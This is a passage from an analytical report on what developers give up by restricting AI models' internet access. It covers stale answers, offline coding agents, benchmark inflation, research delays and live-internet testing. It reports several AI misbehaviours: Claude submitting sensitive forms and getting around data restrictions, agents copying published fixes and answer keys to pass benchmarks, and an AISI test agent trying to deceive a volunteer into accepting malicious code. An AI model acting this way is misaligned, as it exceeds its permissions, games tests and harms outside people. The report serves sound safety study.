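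Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides evidence closer to ordinary use, since it covers the company's own use of Claude as well as tests. In some cases, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. In others, it got around restrictions on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins. But customers ask agents to submit forms every day, so a mistake of this kind is easier to imagine in a released product than an attack on a company's database.

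## What developers give up by restricting access

Every restriction that would have prevented one of these incidents also has drawbacks. Users get out-of-date answers, or the model can't finish a task. Research slows down while engineers rebuild the systems it runs on, and tests of a disconnected model are less realistic. A developer may also lose customers to a rival that restricts access less.

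### Stale answers and unfinished tasks

A stored copy of the web helps more with recent facts if the developer refreshes it often. Suppose a fact changes once every *L* days on average and the developer refreshes the copy every *T* days. The copy is then *T*/2 days old on average, so if *T* is much shorter than *L*, about *T*/(2*L*) of the answers will be out of date. With a weekly refresh, that is about 12 percent for a blender price that changes monthly, but only about 0.2 percent for the name of a company's chief executive if the job changes hands every five years.

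Some tasks hardly need a connection. OpenAI kept ChatGPT's 2023 code interpreter offline to prevent model-written code from having unintended effects on the outside world. In early user studies, OpenAI found the tool especially useful for solving mathematical problems, analyzing data and converting files. Users can supply the material for all these tasks, so OpenAI gave up fairly little.

The day after the announcement, the AI safety researcher davidad (2023) pointed out on Twitter that OpenAI had also partnered with Zapier, whose plugin let ChatGPT take more than 50,000 actions across 5,000 apps. ChatGPT could therefore still act online, even though its code tool was offline. But OpenAI had some reason to treat the two differently, because a plugin offers a fixed set of actions, while a program with an open connection can send any data anywhere.

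Restricting access became a bigger drawback with coding agents, because an agent that cannot download a missing package may be unable to run the program it is editing. Codex worked only offline when it launched on May 16, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025).

OpenAI kept Codex offline for 18 days. On June 3, it let users turn on internet access so that Codex could "install dependencies, upgrade packages, run tests that need external resources", as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’* reported. McKay's *OpenAI's Codex Gets a Major Upgrade* says developers had been asking for this. In his announcement, quoted in Willison's *Codex agent internet access* (2025), Sam Altman warned of "complex tradeoffs".

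Some users complained about the restriction. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Codex missing internet access controls*, one wrote that Codex without the internet was "almost useless" on new projects. Another, whose internet access setting had disappeared, offered to pay an extra 10 to 15 dollars for it. A few complaints can't show how common the problem was, but they are plausible because an agent has the most to install on a new project.

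ChatGPT's code tool gained network access more slowly. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*, Willison (2026) describes noticing the change when he asked ChatGPT for 20 years of Los Angeles air quality data and it downloaded a spreadsheet to analyze. It could also install packages through a proxy, but its code still could not contact other sites directly. Willison found no documentation of the change, so OpenAI's reasons are unclear.

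In July 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. The code it runs has real internet access, while the code tool in ordinary chats is still blocked from the internet and seems to have lost the ability to install packages, according to a summary of Willison's later tests by news.baeke.info (2026).

Taking only some of a model's tools offline can also lead it to use the wrong one. In *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a user reports that ChatGPT tried to read Apple's documentation with its offline code tool and failed, although its built-in search could have found the page.

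### Lower scores without lost ability

A model may also score lower offline because it can no longer look up the answers to a test. SWE-bench Pro, for example, uses real bugs from public software projects, and an agent with internet access can copy the published fixes.

The audit that *Arctic-SWE* cites comes from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting. The auditor saw the problem and everything the agent did, but not whether the agent passed. It found that the agent had looked up the fix on the public web in 57 percent of runs and found it in the project's bundled history in 9 percent. In 63 percent of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

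Cursor then removed the history and blocked the network, except for a proxy that let agents download packages. It also ran SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test in several programming languages. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Model and test | Ordinary setup | Restricted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, Pro | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| Composer 2.5, Pro | 74.7 | 54.0 |
| Opus 4.8, Multilingual | 91.2 | 82.0 |
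| Composer 2.5, Multilingual | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5, Multilingual | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Opus 4.6, Multilingual | 76.3 | 76.1 |

Opus 4.8 could solve many of the SWE-bench Pro problems whose answers it had looked up. If 63 percent of its successes came from retrieval, it retrieved answers to about 55 percent of all the problems and worked out another 32 percent. In the restricted setup, it solved 73 percent. Assuming it still solved the 32 percent it had worked out before, the other 41 points amount to about three-quarters of the problems whose answers it had retrieved.

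The shortcut also changed which model scored higher. On the multilingual test, Cursor's Composer 2.5 beat the older Opus 4.6 by about three points in the ordinary setup but lost by more than four in the restricted one. A customer relying on the first result could easily have bought the model that was worse at programming. The finding is more credible because it reflects badly on Cursor's own model, though Jain also uses it to argue for tests built from private code, such as Cursor's.

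Disconnecting an agent does not prevent cheating if the answers are already in its files. *Arctic-SWE* describes a smaller check with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which solved 39 of 60 problems in the ordinary setup and 30 in an isolated one. It cheated in 19 of the ordinary runs, using the bundled project history in 17 and the network in seven, sometimes both. The AI company Poolside had the same problem in training. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that one model's SWE-bench Pro score rose 20 percent over a weekend, to about 64 percent, because the project histories contained the fixes.

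Researchers at three Chinese institutions have since built a corrected version of the test. One highly ranked model scored 21.48 percentage points lower on it, according to *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a post on Daniel Vaughan's blog.

Cheating does not explain all of a drop like this. A programmer may read documentation online while fixing a bug, and a blocked agent can't. Jain therefore recommends deciding what a test should measure before choosing its network rules. Removing web access would make some tests pointless, such as BrowseComp, which tests web research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) mentions two BrowseComp runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 found and decoded the answer key online. A stored copy of the web without the answer key could preserve the test.

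### Slower research

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gives the most direct account of what a developer gives up by isolating its models. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Many jobs involving its new Astra model were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which should have shortened the delay for the research most likely to make models safer.

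OpenAI gave no dollar figure for the delay of its Astra model, and there are few similar cases to compare it with. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity concerns.

OpenAI reported that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it monitors (inference means running models rather than training them). If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, the overhead would be about 10 percent of total inference compute, but the company did not say what share it monitors. The overhead also varies a lot between jobs.

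Developers also give up staff time. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

A developer that let its models use the live web would need at least as much monitoring, so not all of this work results from keeping them offline. Some of the other work also helped people outside OpenAI. Kitson reports that the company used hundreds of billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) to have its models attack the new barriers, then contributed security fixes to several open-source projects.

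Weak isolation can delay research too. OpenAI's main training stopped for almost two weeks after the September incident, about as long as the August pause. Even the stricter arrangement leaves some outside connections open, which OpenAI said were still needed for some monitoring and testing.

### Whether to test models on the live internet

A test on the live internet can reveal behavior that an offline test would miss, but it can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026, this happened to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

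According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI deliberately connected its cybersecurity tests to the internet because it wanted to measure what models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, and because the agents needed to download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized actions aimed at real people or organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, and the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, but acknowledged that some attempts had come close.

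An offline test would have protected the volunteer, but AISI might not have learned that a model would try to deceive a real person without being told to. The institute had not seen this behavior so clearly before.

Dan Lahav, the chief executive of the testing company Irregular, argues for giving models controlled access to realistic environments, including the internet. In Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), he said that measuring a model's abilities meant getting "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) noted that Irregular had an interest in the debate, because its misconfigurations had let models reach the internet during tests.

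Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tested and did not plan to restore it without a new way to contain them, according to a source cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping tested models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures". Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI wanted networks with no outside connection but doubted that companies would pay for them "until they're forced to", according to ZURB's *OpenAI's test model hacked Hugging Face and the lab heard about it*.

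Federico Charosky, founder of the security company Quorum Cyber, argued that models were already being tested on the internet, whether or not anyone intended it, and that "the damage is done". That is a poor reason to run more tests online, since each one can affect someone new.

Lahav's argument is stronger, but an imitation of the internet can reproduce some dangerous behavior, as Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident did. However, Anthropic knew what to look for because the real incident had already happened. An offline test is therefore better suited to checking for a known problem than to discovering a new one.

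A live test that is worth the risk may not need many runs. AISI found problems in 10 runs, nine of which were among its 43 runs of Mythos 5. At that rate, 10 runs would have about a 90 percent chance of showing the behavior at least once (1 − (34/43)¹⁰). The true chance could be lower, because some agents found and reused what others had left online. But a tester who watched 10 runs live could have found out much of what AISI learned, with far fewer chances for harm.

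AISI had not watched its runs this way. The alert came from its general security monitoring, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is adding live monitoring and narrower network controls. Security expert Bruce Schneier called these lessons "good" in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI plans to review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access, according to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization*.

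### Customers who might leave

There is little evidence that restrictions drive customers to rivals. The complaints from frustrated Codex users don't show that they left. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (2026) mentions reports that Work and Codex together had passed 10 million users within three weeks of Work's release. Codex has become popular even though its network access is off by default, though it probably helps that users can change the setting.

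Developers may feel more pressure from published test scores. *Arctic-SWE* warns that isolation lowers its models' scores compared with those from open setups. A developer that blocks online shortcuts can therefore look worse than a rival that allows them, even if its model is better. Requiring all developers to publish their network rules with their scores would remove much of that disadvantage.

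### A choice between three research assistants

Suppose a company can offer a research assistant offline, with a stored copy of the web, or with live access for both reading and posting. The figures here are all assumptions. Out of every 10,000 requests:

- 5,000 need only the user's own material or well-known facts.
- 3,500 need information that is in the stored copy. The offline version can answer half of these from memory.
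- 1,000 need something newer than the stored copy.
- 500 require the assistant to post something or submit a form.

Each completed request is worth $2 to the user, and the stored copy costs five cents per request to maintain. With live access, one request in 10,000 leads to an unwanted action online, which does $1,000 of damage on average. Users can copy harmful text out of all three versions, so the comparison leaves out the damage that text does.

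| Version | Requests completed | Value to users | Cost of stored copy | Expected damage | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 6,750 | $13,500 | $0 | $0 | $13,500 |
| Stored copy | 8,500 | $17,000 | $500 | $0 | $16,500 |
| Live reading and posting | 10,000 | $20,000 | $0 | $1,000 | $19,000 |

Live access has the highest net benefit, but this result depends heavily on the average damage from an unwanted action. If the average is above $3,500, the stored copy is better than live access, and above $6,500, even the offline version is better. At an average of $10,000, the net benefit of live access falls to only $10,000.

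A rare disaster could have the same effect. A one-in-a-million chance per request of $10 million in damage would add $100,000 to the expected damage from 10,000 requests, making live access far worse than either alternative. The company probably wouldn't discover this risk in a trial, since about nine in ten trials of 100,000 requests would include no such disaster.

The best choice of version also depends on whether reading or posting causes the damage. In the earlier case where the average damage is $10,000, if posting causes nine-tenths of it, a live version that could only read would complete 9,500 requests, worth $19,000, with $1,000 of expected damage. Its net benefit of $18,000 would be higher than that of any of the three original versions.

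The company may choose differently if other people pay for the damage. If it pays only a tenth of the $10,000 cost, and moderators and website owners pay the rest, live access seems worth $19,000 to the company and its users, although the net benefit to everyone is only $10,000.

Rivals complicate the choice further. Suppose the company offers the stored copy and loses 30 percent of its requests to a rival with live access. If the rival's product is equally dangerous, the combined net benefit is

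0.7 × $16,500 + 0.3 × $10,000 = $14,550.

That is still better than the $10,000 from offering live access itself. But if the rival's product does three times as much damage, every 10,000 requests it handles produce a net loss of $10,000, and the combined benefit falls to $8,550. Offering live access would then be better, even though it is the worst of the three choices when nobody can switch. A company that opens access because its rivals are careless therefore needs to know how many customers would leave and how much more damage the rivals would do.
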